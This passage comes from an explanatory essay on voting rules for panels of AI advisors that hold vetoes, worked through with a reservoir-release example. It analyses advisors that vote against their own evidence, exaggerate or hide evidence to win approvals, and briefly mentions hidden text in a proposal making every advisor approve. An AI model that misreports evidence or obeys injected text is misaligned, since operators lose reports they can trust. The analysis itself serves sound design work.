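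Opposed priorities may lower the correlation by leading advisors to consider different evidence. *Interpreted and generated signals* (Hong and Page, 2009) studies predictions that people make by interpreting some of a situation's attributes, and shows that when such predictions are independent, their correctness is negatively correlated. In the model in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012), people who consider identical attributes make perfectly correlated predictions, while those who consider entirely different attributes make negatively correlated ones.

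Suppose, for example, that a release is good if at least two of three conditions hold: a large storm is coming, the lake is nearly full, and the ground upstream is saturated. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the others. One advisor approves whenever a large storm is forecast, and the other whenever the lake is nearly full. Four of the eight equally likely combinations of conditions are good, and each advisor approves three of the good ones and one of the bad. If their errors were independent, both advisors would approve 56 percent of good releases and 6 percent of bad ones. Instead, both approve 50 percent of the good ones and none of the bad. A good release fails at most one condition, so at least one advisor always approves it. The advisors therefore wrongly reject different releases, and their two 25 percent rejection rates add up to 50 percent.

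Opposed instructions have this effect only if they change what the advisors look at, and using different evidence can make each advisor less accurate. Hong and colleagues simulated people who earned more for a correct prediction when fewer others were correct. When these people also learned in isolation, they formed the most accurate majorities but were individually the least accurate. When approval must be unanimous, a single mistaken rejection stops a good action, whereas a majority could outvote it.

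### Five advisors

Each additional veto blocks more good releases. If five independent advisors must all approve, 33 percent of good releases pass (0.8⁵), as do 0.2 percent of bad ones (0.3⁵). The assumption of independence matters even more with five advisors than with two. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives inequalities that bound the result of combining several tests, whatever the correlation between them. For five advisors who each approve 80 percent of good releases, the share that passes can range from 80 percent, if they all make the same mistakes, down to zero, if each rejects a different fifth of the good releases.

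With five advisors, the operator can also choose a rule between the extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, work out how many approvals a committee should require. Their condition amounts to weighing each vote as evidence. The operator starts with the ratio *G*/*L* and multiplies it by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, for each approval and by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, for each rejection. The release is worth making if the result is above 1, so the best rule requires the smallest number of approvals that brings it above 1.

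| Approvals required out of five | Good releases passed | Bad releases passed | Best when *G*/*L* is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 83% | 56 and 525 |
| 2 | 99% | 47% | 6 and 56 |
| 3 | 94% | 16% | 0.65 and 6 |
| 4 | 74% | 3% | 0.07 and 0.65 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.2% | 0.007 and 0.07 |

Four approvals and one rejection are strong evidence that a release is good, so requiring the fifth approval makes sense only if the total loss at stake is more than about 14 times the total gain. When the stakes are equal, a majority of five advisors obtains 78 percent of the value that a perfect judge would, compared with 55 percent for two advisors who must both approve and 33 percent for five who must all approve. Adding advisors therefore helps if the operator keeps the threshold moderate, but can do harm if each advisor has a veto.

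In the 1988 paper's general results, the best threshold is higher when proposals are worse. It also rises as the committee grows, but by less than one approval for each added member. If members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, it rises by one approval for every two added members. A designer who adds reviewers and still requires unanimity is therefore raising the threshold too quickly, unless the stakes are so lopsided that unanimity is still the best rule for the larger committee. When the two error rates are equal, the best threshold also moves closer to a simple majority as members' judgment improves, so a threshold that suited an older, weaker AI advisor could be too strict for its replacement.

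### When anyone can act alone

The opposite problem arises when each of several parties can act without the others' consent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe scientists who could each publish a dangerous discovery and countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. All of them care about the common good, but their estimates of the action's value contain errors. The party with the most favourable estimate acts, and the more parties there are, the more likely it is that someone's estimate is far too high. The group therefore acts too often, even though no member is biased towards acting.

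In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent sees the true value of an action plus a random error, and acts if the total is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts rises to about 50 percent. They point out that vetoes create the reverse problem. If an action is worth +1 and any of four agents can block it, at least one will do so about half the time. With two agents, the chance of a veto is 29 percent.

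The unilateralist's curse supports a veto when anyone could otherwise act alone. If either reservoir advisor could open the gates alone, 51 percent of bad releases would go ahead, and requiring both approvals would reduce that to 9 percent. But the share of good releases rejected would rise from 4 to 36 percent, so the change is worthwhile only below the break-even ratio of 1.31. The change is more likely to be worthwhile when harm is irreversible, because the loss from a bad action is greater, while the operator can often propose a rejected action again. A release before a storm is an exception because there is little time to propose it again.

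A group can stop its members from acting alone without giving each of them a veto. In simulations by Bostrom and colleagues, a majority vote among five agents did almost as well as someone who knew the action's true value. With only two advisors, a majority requires both to agree, but the paper also suggests letting an arbitrary member, such as the tallest, decide for the group, which would also work for two. This removes the group's bias towards acting or blocking but does not protect against that member's own mistakes.

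Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument: much progress has come from mavericks whom a group would have stopped. They reply that strong habits of deference may have held people back in past societies, in which case the unilateralist's curse moved the amount of independent action closer to the right level. They accept that more conformity would make matters worse where a group already leans against action. Two advisors with vetoes are such a group, so the curse gives no reason to add a third veto.

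### Advisors that change their standards

So far, each advisor's error rates have stayed the same under every rule. But a designer could make an advisor stricter when it can act alone and more lenient when another advisor must also approve. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best standard for two agents when the values of actions are centred on zero and both the values and the agents' errors have a standard deviation of 1. If either agent can act alone, each should act only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54. By symmetry, if either can veto, each should block an action only if its estimate is below −0.54. The veto standard is more lenient because a veto makes a difference only when the other advisor approves, and that approval is itself evidence in the action's favour.

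Such adjustments can reverse the ranking of the rules. Suppose that good releases are worth 1, bad ones are worth −1, and only 40 percent of proposals are good. Each advisor's estimate can be wrong by up to 2 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. If either advisor may approve, the best cut-off is 1, the highest estimate that a bad release can produce. Each advisor then approves half of the good releases, and together they approve 75 percent of the good and none of the bad. If both must approve, the best cut-off is −1, the lowest estimate that a good release can produce. All the good releases then pass, along with a quarter of the bad ones. The average value per proposal is 0.30 if either may approve and 0.25 if both must.

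Sah and Stiglitz's 1984 paper found that when advisors' errors have a firm limit, letting either advisor approve a proposal works better than requiring both whenever fewer than half of the proposals are good. If the advisors instead approved a fixed 80 percent of good releases and 30 percent of bad ones, requiring both approvals would work better for the same mix of proposals. The results differ partly because the limit on errors lets a strict advisor reject every bad release. The first result also depends on each advisor applying the cut-off that its designer chose.

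## Do advisors report honestly when each holds a veto?

An advisor that knows the voting rule can become more willing to approve even if its designer hasn't changed its standard, so its vote no longer simply reflects its evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled this behaviour in juries in *Convicting the Innocent* and concluded that requiring a unanimous verdict can lead to a high probability of both convicting innocent defendants and acquitting guilty ones.

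### Voting against the evidence

Suppose three advisors share the same goal, and half of all proposed releases are good. Each advisor has a private piece of evidence that points the right way 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. An honest advisor approves a release when its own evidence favours it and vetoes it otherwise.

Now take an advisor whose evidence is unfavourable. On that evidence alone, the chance that the release is good is 30 percent. But if either of the others vetoes, the release fails whatever this advisor does, so its vote matters only when both others approve. If they are honest, the evidence in that case is two to one in favour:

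chance of a good release = (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.147 / 0.210 = 70%.

An advisor that needs less than 70 percent confidence will therefore approve against its own evidence. With only two advisors, one unfavourable piece of evidence offsets one favourable piece, so the chance is 50 percent. The effect is weaker for a pair because an advisor that needs more than 50 percent confidence still vetoes. With twelve advisors, the chance is above 99.9 percent.

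Unlike most effects of a veto, this one favours action. It is also self-limiting, because if every advisor approved regardless of its evidence, the others' approvals would carry no information, and an advisor with unfavourable evidence would be back at 30 percent. In equilibrium, where no advisor can do better by changing its behaviour alone, advisors with unfavourable evidence approve some of the time. If a wrongful approval is as bad as a wrongful rejection, they do so 31 percent of the time in a group of three and 82 percent in a group of twelve.

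| Rule and behaviour | Good releases passed | Bad releases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Three advisors, all must approve, honest | 34% | 3% |
| Three advisors, all must approve, strategic | 50% | 14% |
| Three advisors, two must approve, honest | 78% | 22% |
| Twelve advisors, all must approve, honest | 1% | almost none |
| Twelve advisors, all must approve, strategic | 52% | 21% |
| Twelve advisors, seven must approve, honest | 88% | 4% |

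Under the unanimity rule, strategic voting helps these groups. It raises the share of correct decisions by three advisors from 66 to 68 percent and keeps the group of twelve from rejecting nearly everything. But unanimity is still less accurate than a majority, and with twelve advisors it does worse on both kinds of error. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, show that the problem persists when evidence comes in fine gradations rather than being simply for or against. As a jury grows, the chance of a mistake falls to zero under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes, but not under unanimity. They also cite laboratory results by McKelvey and Palfrey that roughly match the predictions for human voters.

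Whether AI advisors behave this way probably depends on what they know. An advisor that does not know the voting rule cannot reason about when its vote will matter. An advisor that learns from the group's results could acquire the habit without explicit reasoning, because approving against its evidence improves those results. A language model that gives way in discussion also approves against its own evidence, but through a different mechanism.

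Such approvals make a unanimous vote less informative. A good release is about 13 times as likely as a bad one to win every vote from three honest advisors, but less than four times as likely with three strategic ones. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* examines a more extreme case, the ancient Jewish high court's rule that a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. If a ruler may have captured the whole court, a unanimous conviction could be the ruler's work, while a single dissent shows that the judges were free. An AI panel has a similar weakness if text hidden in a proposal can make every advisor approve. By Dewan's formula, once the chance of this exceeds about 17 percent, two approvals and a veto from three advisors are better evidence for a release than three approvals. This reversal cannot happen with two advisors, because a split vote between them is no evidence either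 way.

### A new hearing or a straw poll

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a jury acquits unless it agrees to convict. But in 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and is hung if it cannot agree on either (Povilonis, 2026). Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added mistrials to the model and, separately, allowed jurors to communicate. He found that with either change, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

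The example of the three advisors shows why allowing a mistrial encourages honest reporting. With mistrials, a release goes ahead if all three approve, is permanently rejected if all three reject, and otherwise gets a new hearing with fresh evidence. When honest advisors all agree, they are right 93 percent of the time. Suppose one advisor has unfavourable evidence and the other two approve. If it approves too, the decision will be right 70 percent of the time. If it dissents, it forces a new hearing, and the eventual decision will be right 93 percent of the time, so it does better to dissent. If the other two reject, its honest vote settles the matter at once, and a false approval would only cause delay.

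The drawback is that 63 percent of hearings end without a decision, so a case needs 2.7 hearings on average. The method also requires new evidence, because running the same models again on the same gauge readings will mostly reproduce the same votes. If a storm will arrive before the next hearing, a hung vote has the same effect as a rejection because the gates stay where they are, and advisors again have an incentive to approve against the evidence.

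Coughlan's other remedy is a straw poll, a non-binding vote whose results the jurors see before the real one. If two advisors report favourable evidence and one reports unfavourable evidence, all three then put the chance of a good release at 70 percent. They all want the same decision and vote for it, so the voting rule no longer affects the outcome. In the example, unanimity and majority rule both pass 78 percent of good releases and 22 percent of bad ones. Duggan and Martinelli note that one poll is enough when evidence is simply for or against, but that finer gradations are harder to convey. This limit should affect language models less than jurors who can only vote, because the models can exchange their full evidence in writing.

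### Opposed goals and the incentive to mislead

The straw poll works because the advisors want the same decision once they know the same facts. Opposed advisors, by definition, sometimes disagree even then. According to *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013), even a tiny chance that members would still disagree after sharing everything rules out, in the standard model, an equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly and then votes honestly.

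At the reservoir, each of two advisors might have a private report on whether a storm is coming. Each report is right 70 percent of the time, and the chance of a storm before either report is 50 percent. The flood advisor approves a large release if the chance of a storm is at least 40 percent, and the supply advisor approves it only if the chance is at least 75 percent. If both reports predict a storm, the chance is 84 percent, and both advisors approve. If the reports disagree, the chance is 50 percent, and the supply advisor vetoes the release.

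A flood advisor whose report shows no storm therefore gains by claiming that it does. If the supply advisor's report shows a storm, the false claim raises that advisor's estimate from 50 to 84 percent and wins its approval. If the supply advisor's report also shows no storm, the claim raises its estimate only to 50 percent, and the supply advisor still vetoes. The claim cannot force the flood advisor into a release it does not want, because it can still veto. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, prove more generally that unanimity cannot support complete honesty in any committee of two or more whose members might disagree about what the full evidence justifies. Their proof assumes that some evidence could persuade each member either way and that everyone agrees which way a piece of evidence points.

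The flood advisor's false claims favour action but may lead to more inaction. A supply advisor that understands the flood advisor's incentive will disregard its report. Even when the supply advisor's own report indicates a storm, it then puts the chance of one at only 70 percent, below the 75 percent it needs to approve a release, so it vetoes every release. Honest reporting would have allowed a release before 49 percent of real storms. If the supply advisor needed only 60 percent, it would instead approve some releases that it would have vetoed had it seen both reports.

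Majority rule can give members of larger committees a reason to report honestly. In an example from Austen-Smith and Feddersen, three jurors don't know whether the others are strict or lenient. A lenient juror who exaggerates the evidence of guilt might win over two strict jurors, but might also mislead two lenient ones into a conviction that all three would regret. With evidence that is 70 percent accurate, their formula makes honesty the best policy for both types when the chance that another juror is strict is between about 43 and 57 percent. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) reaches a similar condition, that members of every type must be optimistic that most of the group shares their preferences. Under unanimity, exaggerating no longer carries this risk, because a juror who exaggerated can still block the conviction. Majority rule doesn't help a pair of advisors, since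 a majority of two requires both to agree.

People are often more honest than these models predict. Deimen and colleagues cite experiments by Goeree and Yariv in which committee members with differing preferences often told the truth and gave weight to what others told them. Language models may also have picked up honest habits from people, but a designer who trains an advisor to win approvals rewards the misreporting that the theory predicts.

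Advisors' incentives change when they must provide evidence that the other side can check. If the flood advisor has to produce the storm report itself, it can withhold an unfavourable report but cannot invent a favourable one. The supply advisor can then treat silence as a sign that the report shows no storm, so a flood advisor with a real storm report will produce it. The evaluators in de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz's experiment had to support their objections, but in this model the dishonest reports come from the side that wants to act, so approvals need the same support.

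### Separating "no" from "veto"

Under unanimity, an advisor can use its vote to report unfavourable evidence only by blocking the action. The same vote must express both "I have contrary evidence" and "I refuse". *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) studies a rule that separates the two messages. Each voter chooses "yes", "no" or "veto", and a reform passes if more than half of the voters choose "yes" and nobody chooses "veto".

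Their model has two types of voter. Some want the reform only if it is good and are unsure whether it is. Others would lose from it either way and always prefer the status quo. Voters of the second type always veto, so the rule protects a minority as well as unanimity does. Voters of the first type can ignore the possibility of a veto, because their own votes make no difference if anyone vetoes. They therefore vote as they would in a group where everyone shared their goal.

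Under Bouton and colleagues' rule, the three advisors in the example with no committed opponent each vote "yes" or "no" according to their evidence. The group decides correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent under unanimity with strategic voting. An advisor that would always lose from the release blocks it under either rule. Bouton and colleagues prove that their rule does at least as well as both majority rule and unanimity, and strictly better than at least one of them, whatever the accuracy of the evidence and the chance of a committed opponent. They also show that no voter would object to replacing unanimity with their rule, even after learning its own preferences and evidence.

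Voters who share the goal sometimes need the veto too. Suppose each of the three advisors monitors an alarm that sounds for 2 percent of good releases and 50 percent of bad ones. If one alarm sounds and the other two stay silent, there is only a 13 percent chance that the release is good, so an advisor that hears its alarm should block the release whatever the others have seen. Unanimity works well when the evidence is this strong, and the two rules then give the same result.

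These benefits require a minimum number of "yes" votes as well as an option to abstain, so that abstentions can add up to a rejection. If a measure passes whenever nobody objects, abstaining has the same effect as voting "yes". The European Union moved in this direction in 1997, when the Treaty of Amsterdam let member states abstain on foreign policy without blocking a decision, unless more than a third of them abstained. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018), NATO and the South American trade bloc Mercosur still decide by unanimity or consensus.

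One theoretical weakness is that the new rule has a second equilibrium, in which nobody uses "no" and everyone behaves as under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues argue that this equilibrium is unstable, because once voters with unfavourable evidence choose "no" even occasionally, others with such evidence do better by choosing it too.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) then tested the rule on people in *Unanimous rules in the laboratory* and found that majority rule with a veto outperformed unanimity, as the theory predicts. The model of strategic voting predicted behaviour fairly well, although in some cases a mix of strategic and honest voting fitted the data better. The way the experimenters framed the veto option also affected the results. In theory the labels are interchangeable, since "yes, no, veto" and "yes, abstain, no" can describe the same rule. This finding matters to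 designers because language models that respond to small changes in wording may treat the two sets of labels differently.

The theory assumes an odd number of voters, at least three, so it does not apply directly to two advisors. One "yes" out of two is not a majority, so a single "no" would still block the action. The simplest adaptation is to give the operator a vote. If the operator's evidence is also 70 percent accurate, majority rule passes 78 percent of good releases and 22 percent of bad ones, compared with 49 percent and 9 percent when two honest advisors must both approve. The change is worthwhile if the total potential gain from good releases is more than about 0.43 times the total potential loss from bad ones.

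A designer who does not want a third voter could ask each advisor to estimate the facts and to state separately whether it would refuse the release even if the other advisor's estimate were correct. The operator would combine the estimates to judge the release and treat only the refusal as a veto. This would help a pair that often disagrees about storms but rarely about what to do once the forecast is settled. It would do little for advisors whose goals conflict on nearly every proposal, because they would refuse nearly every time.

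A veto can even make a committed opponent more honest. Under majority rule, a voter that always prefers the status quo has a reason to invent unfavourable evidence, because it needs to persuade others. Bouton and colleagues point out that with a veto it can admit its preference and still block the reform. Austen-Smith and Feddersen's result does not cover such voters, because it assumes everyone can be persuaded. If the supply advisor would never accept a release, it can report candidly and still block one. But a flood advisor that needs the supply advisor's approval still has a reason to exaggerate.

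### Advocates who do not decide

So far the advisors have been given their evidence. In practice someone has to look for it, and opposed goals can make advisors search harder. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a court or other organisation might rely on partisans rather than one impartial investigator to gather information. In the model, a separate decision-maker chooses either the status quo or one of two opposed changes, and can reward investigators only based on that decision.

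An impartial investigator is hard to motivate under such a scheme, because good evidence for one side cancels out good evidence for the other. The reservoir operator might want to know whether there is a strong case for a higher release rate, a strong case for a lower one, or both. Each case exists half the time, independently of the other, and a search finds an existing case 80 percent of the time, so each search succeeds 40 percent of the time. The operator changes the rate if the searches find a case for only one side, and leaves it alone if they find both or neither.

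A single investigator that earns a reward whenever the rate changes will earn it 40 percent of the time after one search and 48 percent of the time after two. The second search adds only 8 percentage points because it often produces evidence that cancels the first finding. Two advocates could instead search one side each, with each earning a reward only when the decision goes its way. A search would then add 24 points to an advocate's chance of earning the reward (0.4 × 0.6). If a search costs 1 unit, the operator must pay an average of 6 units for both searches from the single investigator, but 2 from the pair. If searches succeed at least half the time, no reward for changing the rate will persuade a single investigator to do both.

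AI advisors do not need wages, but searching still uses time and computing power, and rewards in training can create the same incentives. A model rewarded for getting a change approved would also have a reason to hide evidence for one side when it found good evidence for both. Opposed advocates make this harder, because each has an incentive to reveal what the other would leave out. *Partisan Advocates* extends the argument to contracts that pay for the information itself. It finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones and that the decision-maker prefers partisan advocacy to other arrangements.

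Dewatripont and Tirole distinguish two errors that come from missing evidence: inertia, which is keeping the status quo when one side has the better case, and extremism, which is making a change when the full evidence would have balanced. In the reservoir example, if only one side has a strong case and the operator gets only one search, the operator wrongly keeps the rate the same 60 percent of the time. When both advocates search, that falls to 20 percent. If both sides have a strong case, having both search lowers the chance of an unjustified change from 80 to 32 percent. Opposed advisors can thus reduce the bias toward inaction without causing more unjustified changes.

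Neither advocate in this model has a veto. If each could block any change that went against its side, the rate would never move. Neither could win, however good its evidence, so neither would have a reason to search for any. The benefit depends on a decision-maker who can rule against either advocate, as the executive at Thomson Reuters can with the AI advisors Adrian and Elara. Research on voters who must gather their own information gives only limited support to vetoes as an incentive. Bouton and colleagues cite a result by the economist Nicola Persico that unanimity is the best rule for encouraging voters to gather information only if each voter's information is sufficiently precise.

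A veto can encourage the other advisor to look for more evidence if the veto holder is open to persuasion. If a supply advisor won't agree without a 75 percent chance of a storm, the flood advisor has a reason to find a second forecast. But the operator could require the same probability without giving the supply advisor a veto. The veto is needed only if the operator might ignore the summer water supply even after everyone has seen the evidence, and then its purpose is to limit the operator's power.

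## Is it rational to stay put when advisors disagree?

Two advisors can share all their evidence honestly and still disagree about how likely a flood is. If each can veto a change, the operator leaves the gates as they are. In the economist Truman Bewley's theory of choice, this response is reasonable because nobody has shown that a change would be an improvement. His theory is a formal defence of inertia, the principle of leaving the status quo only for an option that is better on every view under consideration. But inertia favours whatever policy is already in force, so the same disagreement can keep opposite policies in place.

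### Bewley's rule

Standard decision theory assumes that a decision-maker can rank any two options. Under uncertainty, this usually means assigning one probability to each event and choosing the option with the highest expected value. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) drops the assumption that any two options can be ranked. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't.

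Bewley's decision-maker considers a whole set of probabilities. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, state the rule for replacing a status quo *g* with an alternative *f*:

choose *f* only if the expected value of *f* is higher than that of *g* under every probability in the set.

In all other cases, the decision maker keeps *g* under the inertia assumption. This becomes a unanimity rule if each advisor supplies one of the probabilities. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) suggests a similar reading for group decisions, in which each set of probabilities represents one expert's belief.

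Suppose releasing water reduces the summer supply by 2 units and prevents a loss of 10 if there is a flood. Both advisors accept these figures and want the best overall result for the town, but the supply advisor puts the chance of a flood at 0.1 and the flood advisor puts it at 0.4. If the chance is *p*, the expected gain from releasing is 10*p* − 2. That is −1 for the supply advisor and +2 for the flood advisor, so the supply advisor vetoes the release.

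Now suppose the dam is already releasing water and the operator proposes to stop. Stopping saves 2 units but brings back the risk of a flood, so the expected gain is 2 − 10*p*. The supply advisor expects a gain of 1 and the flood advisor a loss of 2, so the flood advisor vetoes the change and the release continues. The two cases involve the same beliefs and stakes and differ only in their starting point.

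### The default decides

Releasing is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 0.2. When both advisors' estimates are on the same side of 0.2, the decision is the same whichever option is the default. Otherwise, the default stays in place. The table compares inertia with averaging the advisors' estimates and with maxmin, which picks the option with the best worst case.

| Estimates | Inertia, starting with gates shut | Inertia, starting with a release | Averaging | Maxmin |
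|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| 0.1 and 0.25 | Hold | Release | Hold | Release |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | Hold | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | Release | Release | Release | Release |

A designer who sets the default therefore decides in advance which advisor will win every disagreement of this kind, even though both advisors have the same formal power. The supply advisor wins if the default is to keep the gates shut, and the flood advisor wins if it is to release water.

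The default matters this much because of the inertia assumption. If no option is better under every probability, that shows only that the ranking has a gap. A decision-maker could fill the gap by keeping the status quo, tossing a coin or following the more experienced advisor. Bewley recognised that inertia needs its own defence. The central problem of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is to make the assumption precise and show that it is rational.

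One argument for inertia is that it prevents endless reversals. If either advisor could change the policy alone, then at estimates of 0.1 and 0.4 the flood advisor would start a release, the supply advisor would stop it, and they could repeat this indefinitely. Nakamura and Yanagita describe the underlying trade-off. A rule that requires every probability to favour an option leaves some pairs of options unranked, while a rule that requires only one probability to favour it ranks every pair but can do so inconsistently. However, averaging the estimates also prevents reversals, as long as the estimates stay the same.

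### Two standards of rationality

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) explain in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* how inertia and maxmin can both be rational. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision-maker that it is wrong. Under their axioms, the objective standard is Bewley's test and the subjective standard is maxmin, both applied to the same set of probabilities.

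At estimates of 0.1 and 0.4, the operator can't prove to both advisors that either releasing or holding is better, so the objective standard doesn't settle the choice. Maxmin compares the worst cases. Releasing has a loss of 2 whatever the weather, while holding has an expected loss of 4 if the flood advisor is right. An operator who follows maxmin therefore releases the water whether the gates start open or shut.

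Gilboa and colleagues compare the two standards to criminal and civil law. A criminal court convicts only if the evidence can convince others beyond a reasonable doubt, and otherwise the default verdict is "not guilty". A civil court has two parties in more equal positions and no obvious default, so it has to choose between them on weaker grounds. A system with two vetoes works like a criminal court because it keeps the status quo unless both advisors agree to act. The comparison suggests that this is appropriate when acting wrongly is the more serious error. Criminal courts favour acquittal because convicting an innocent person is especially serious, not because the defendant was free before the trial. At the reservoir, a needless release means a loss of 2 and an avoidable flood means a loss of 10, so similar reasoning would favour releasing water as the default.

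The comparison with science is less favourable to inertia. Scientists can say nothing when a study is inconclusive, but a reservoir operator who changes nothing still has a release policy. Gilboa and colleagues point out that science should not treat "not proven false" as "proven true", although the law treats "not proven guilty" as "proven innocent". An operator who logs rejected proposals should make the same distinction as science, because a veto at estimates of 0.1 and 0.4 is no evidence that holding was the better choice.

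Scientists can also gather more data, but inertia may prevent a decision-maker from doing so. Manski warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that favouring the status quo can stop a society from learning whether innovations work. If the advisors disagree about how a new release schedule would affect the riverbanks, and this blocks every trial of it, the decision-maker may never find out which advisor was right.

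### The limits of maxmin

Maxmin removes the influence of the default, but it can give one advisor control. In the example, the loss from releasing water is certain, so the only worst case that matters is the flood advisor's. The dam releases water whenever that advisor's estimate is above 0.2, even if the other estimate is close to zero. The flood advisor could therefore cause more releases by exaggerating its estimate.

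Maxmin does not always favour action either, because it selects the option with the better worst case, whether or not that option is the status quo. Suppose both advisors put the chance of a flood at 0.4 but disagree about summer rainfall, so that one expects a release to reduce supply by 1 unit and the other expects it to reduce supply by 6. Holding has an expected loss of 4 and releasing has a worst case of 6, so maxmin recommends holding. Averaging the two estimates for a release gives a loss of 3.5, which favours releasing.

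A designer can make a rule stricter than Bewley's, perhaps by accident, by requiring the new option's worst score from any advisor to beat the status quo's best. Suppose a small release causes a loss of 1 and cuts the flood loss from 10 to 5, and the two advisors put the chance of a flood at 0.3 and 0.6. The first advisor expects to lose 3 by holding and 2.5 with the small release. The second expects to lose 6 by holding and 4 with the small release. Both prefer the release, so it passes Bewley's test. It fails the stricter rule because its worst expected loss, 4, is greater than the lowest expected loss from holding, 3. Echenique and colleagues model this stricter rule as the behaviour of people who know the range of outcomes an option can have but find it hard to compare options one scenario at a time. AI advisors can make that comparison, so the system should ask each of them which option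 it prefers instead of comparing ranges.

### From status quo bias to a hidden committee

Bewley started with gaps in a decision-maker's ranking and added inertia. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, instead assumed that people consistently favour their current situation and asked what follows. They give a simpler version in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013). Two of its assumptions are that anyone willing to switch to an option would choose that option alone if it were already their status quo, and that people's choices are consistent as long as the status quo stays the same.

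Masatlioglu and Ok prove that, when the number of options is finite, a person who meets their conditions behaves as if scoring each option on several criteria. The person leaves the status quo only for an option that does at least as well as it on every criterion. If several options qualify, the person picks the one with the highest total score. A person with consistent status quo bias therefore appears to choose like a committee in which every member has a veto.

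The table gives four release plans, scored by advisors with different goals.

| Plan | Flood advisor's score | Supply advisor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gates stuck open | 0 | 0 |
| Old schedule | 1 | 2 |
| Forecast-based plan | 2 | 3 |
| Deep drawdown | 3 | 1 |

If all four plans are available and the gates are stuck, every other plan does better on both scores than leaving them stuck, and the forecast-based plan wins with a total of 5. The forecast-based plan also replaces the old schedule if that is the plan in force. But if a deep drawdown is already in force, the drawdown stays, because every alternative lowers the flood advisor's score. The forecast-based plan has a higher total, but it is ruled out before totals are compared.

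The result means that a designer who wants less inertia may not get it by removing one of two advisors' vetoes. If the remaining AI advisor has a consistent bias towards the status quo, it can behave just like two advisors with vetoes. People often have this bias. Masatlioglu and Ok describe an experiment by Jack Knetsch in which about half of the participants chose the first of two goods when they started with neither, but about 90 percent kept that good when they started with it.

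Status quo bias is also different from caution about uncertain outcomes. In *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, Ortoleva (2008) applies a similar approach to uncertain choices and derives Bewley's test from it. He cites an experiment by Roca and colleagues in which people tended to keep an option with unknown odds even when they could exchange it for one with known odds. In the first example, the supply advisor's veto likewise favors holding, which is a gamble, over releasing, which brings a certain loss of 2.

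Masatlioglu and Ok's criteria can be goals as well as beliefs, so their model covers opposed advisors more directly than Bewley's does. But when the advisors' goals differ, uncertainty no longer justifies the veto, because they can disagree even when a flood is certain. Gilboa and colleagues don't cover this case, because they assume that experts adopt the decision-maker's goals. Protecting people who need the water could still justify the veto.

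### Can a committee with vetoes be exploited?

A common argument for a complete and consistent ranking is that anyone without one will waste resources. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small fee for each exchange and eventually end up with the original option and less money. Economists call this a money pump. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2019 that gaps in a ranking don't create this problem. A committee whose members all hold vetoes can have such gaps, but nobody can use them to take its money.

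If the advisors approve a change only when it raises both their scores, no series of approved changes can lead back to the original plan, or to any plan that both consider worse than the original.

Their choices can still depend on the order in which plans become available. If the gates are stuck and the deep drawdown is the first plan available, the advisors adopt it and never switch. If the old schedule comes first, they adopt that and later switch to the forecast-based plan. No single ranking of the four plans explains this behaviour. Wentworth concluded that a committee with vetoes can represent any system whose preferences have gaps but no cycles, which is close to what Masatlioglu and Ok had found.

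The alignment researcher Nate Soares later persuaded him that this was too generous to the committee. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* explains that avoiding money pumps is a weaker achievement than taking every certain gain. Two advisors who veto everything can't be exploited, but they miss every chance to improve.

### Trading vetoes

Wentworth and David Lorell set out the revised view in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argue that the members of such a committee would gain by agreeing in advance to waive some of their vetoes. Their example, in which two friends choose pizza toppings, has the same scores as the four release plans.

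Suppose the gates are stuck, and each year the regulator offers one of the other three plans at random. The advisors compare only the offered plan with the one in force. The supply advisor vetoes a change from the old schedule to the deep drawdown, and the flood advisor vetoes a change from the drawdown to the forecast-based plan. Under the contract, each gives up that veto. The chances after two years are:

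| | Separate vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Old schedule | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Forecast-based plan | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Deep drawdown | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| Each advisor's average score | 2.11 | 2.22 |

The supply advisor sometimes has to accept a drawdown, and the flood advisor sometimes has to give one up. These effects cancel out here, so the contract just replaces part of the old schedule with a plan both advisors prefer.

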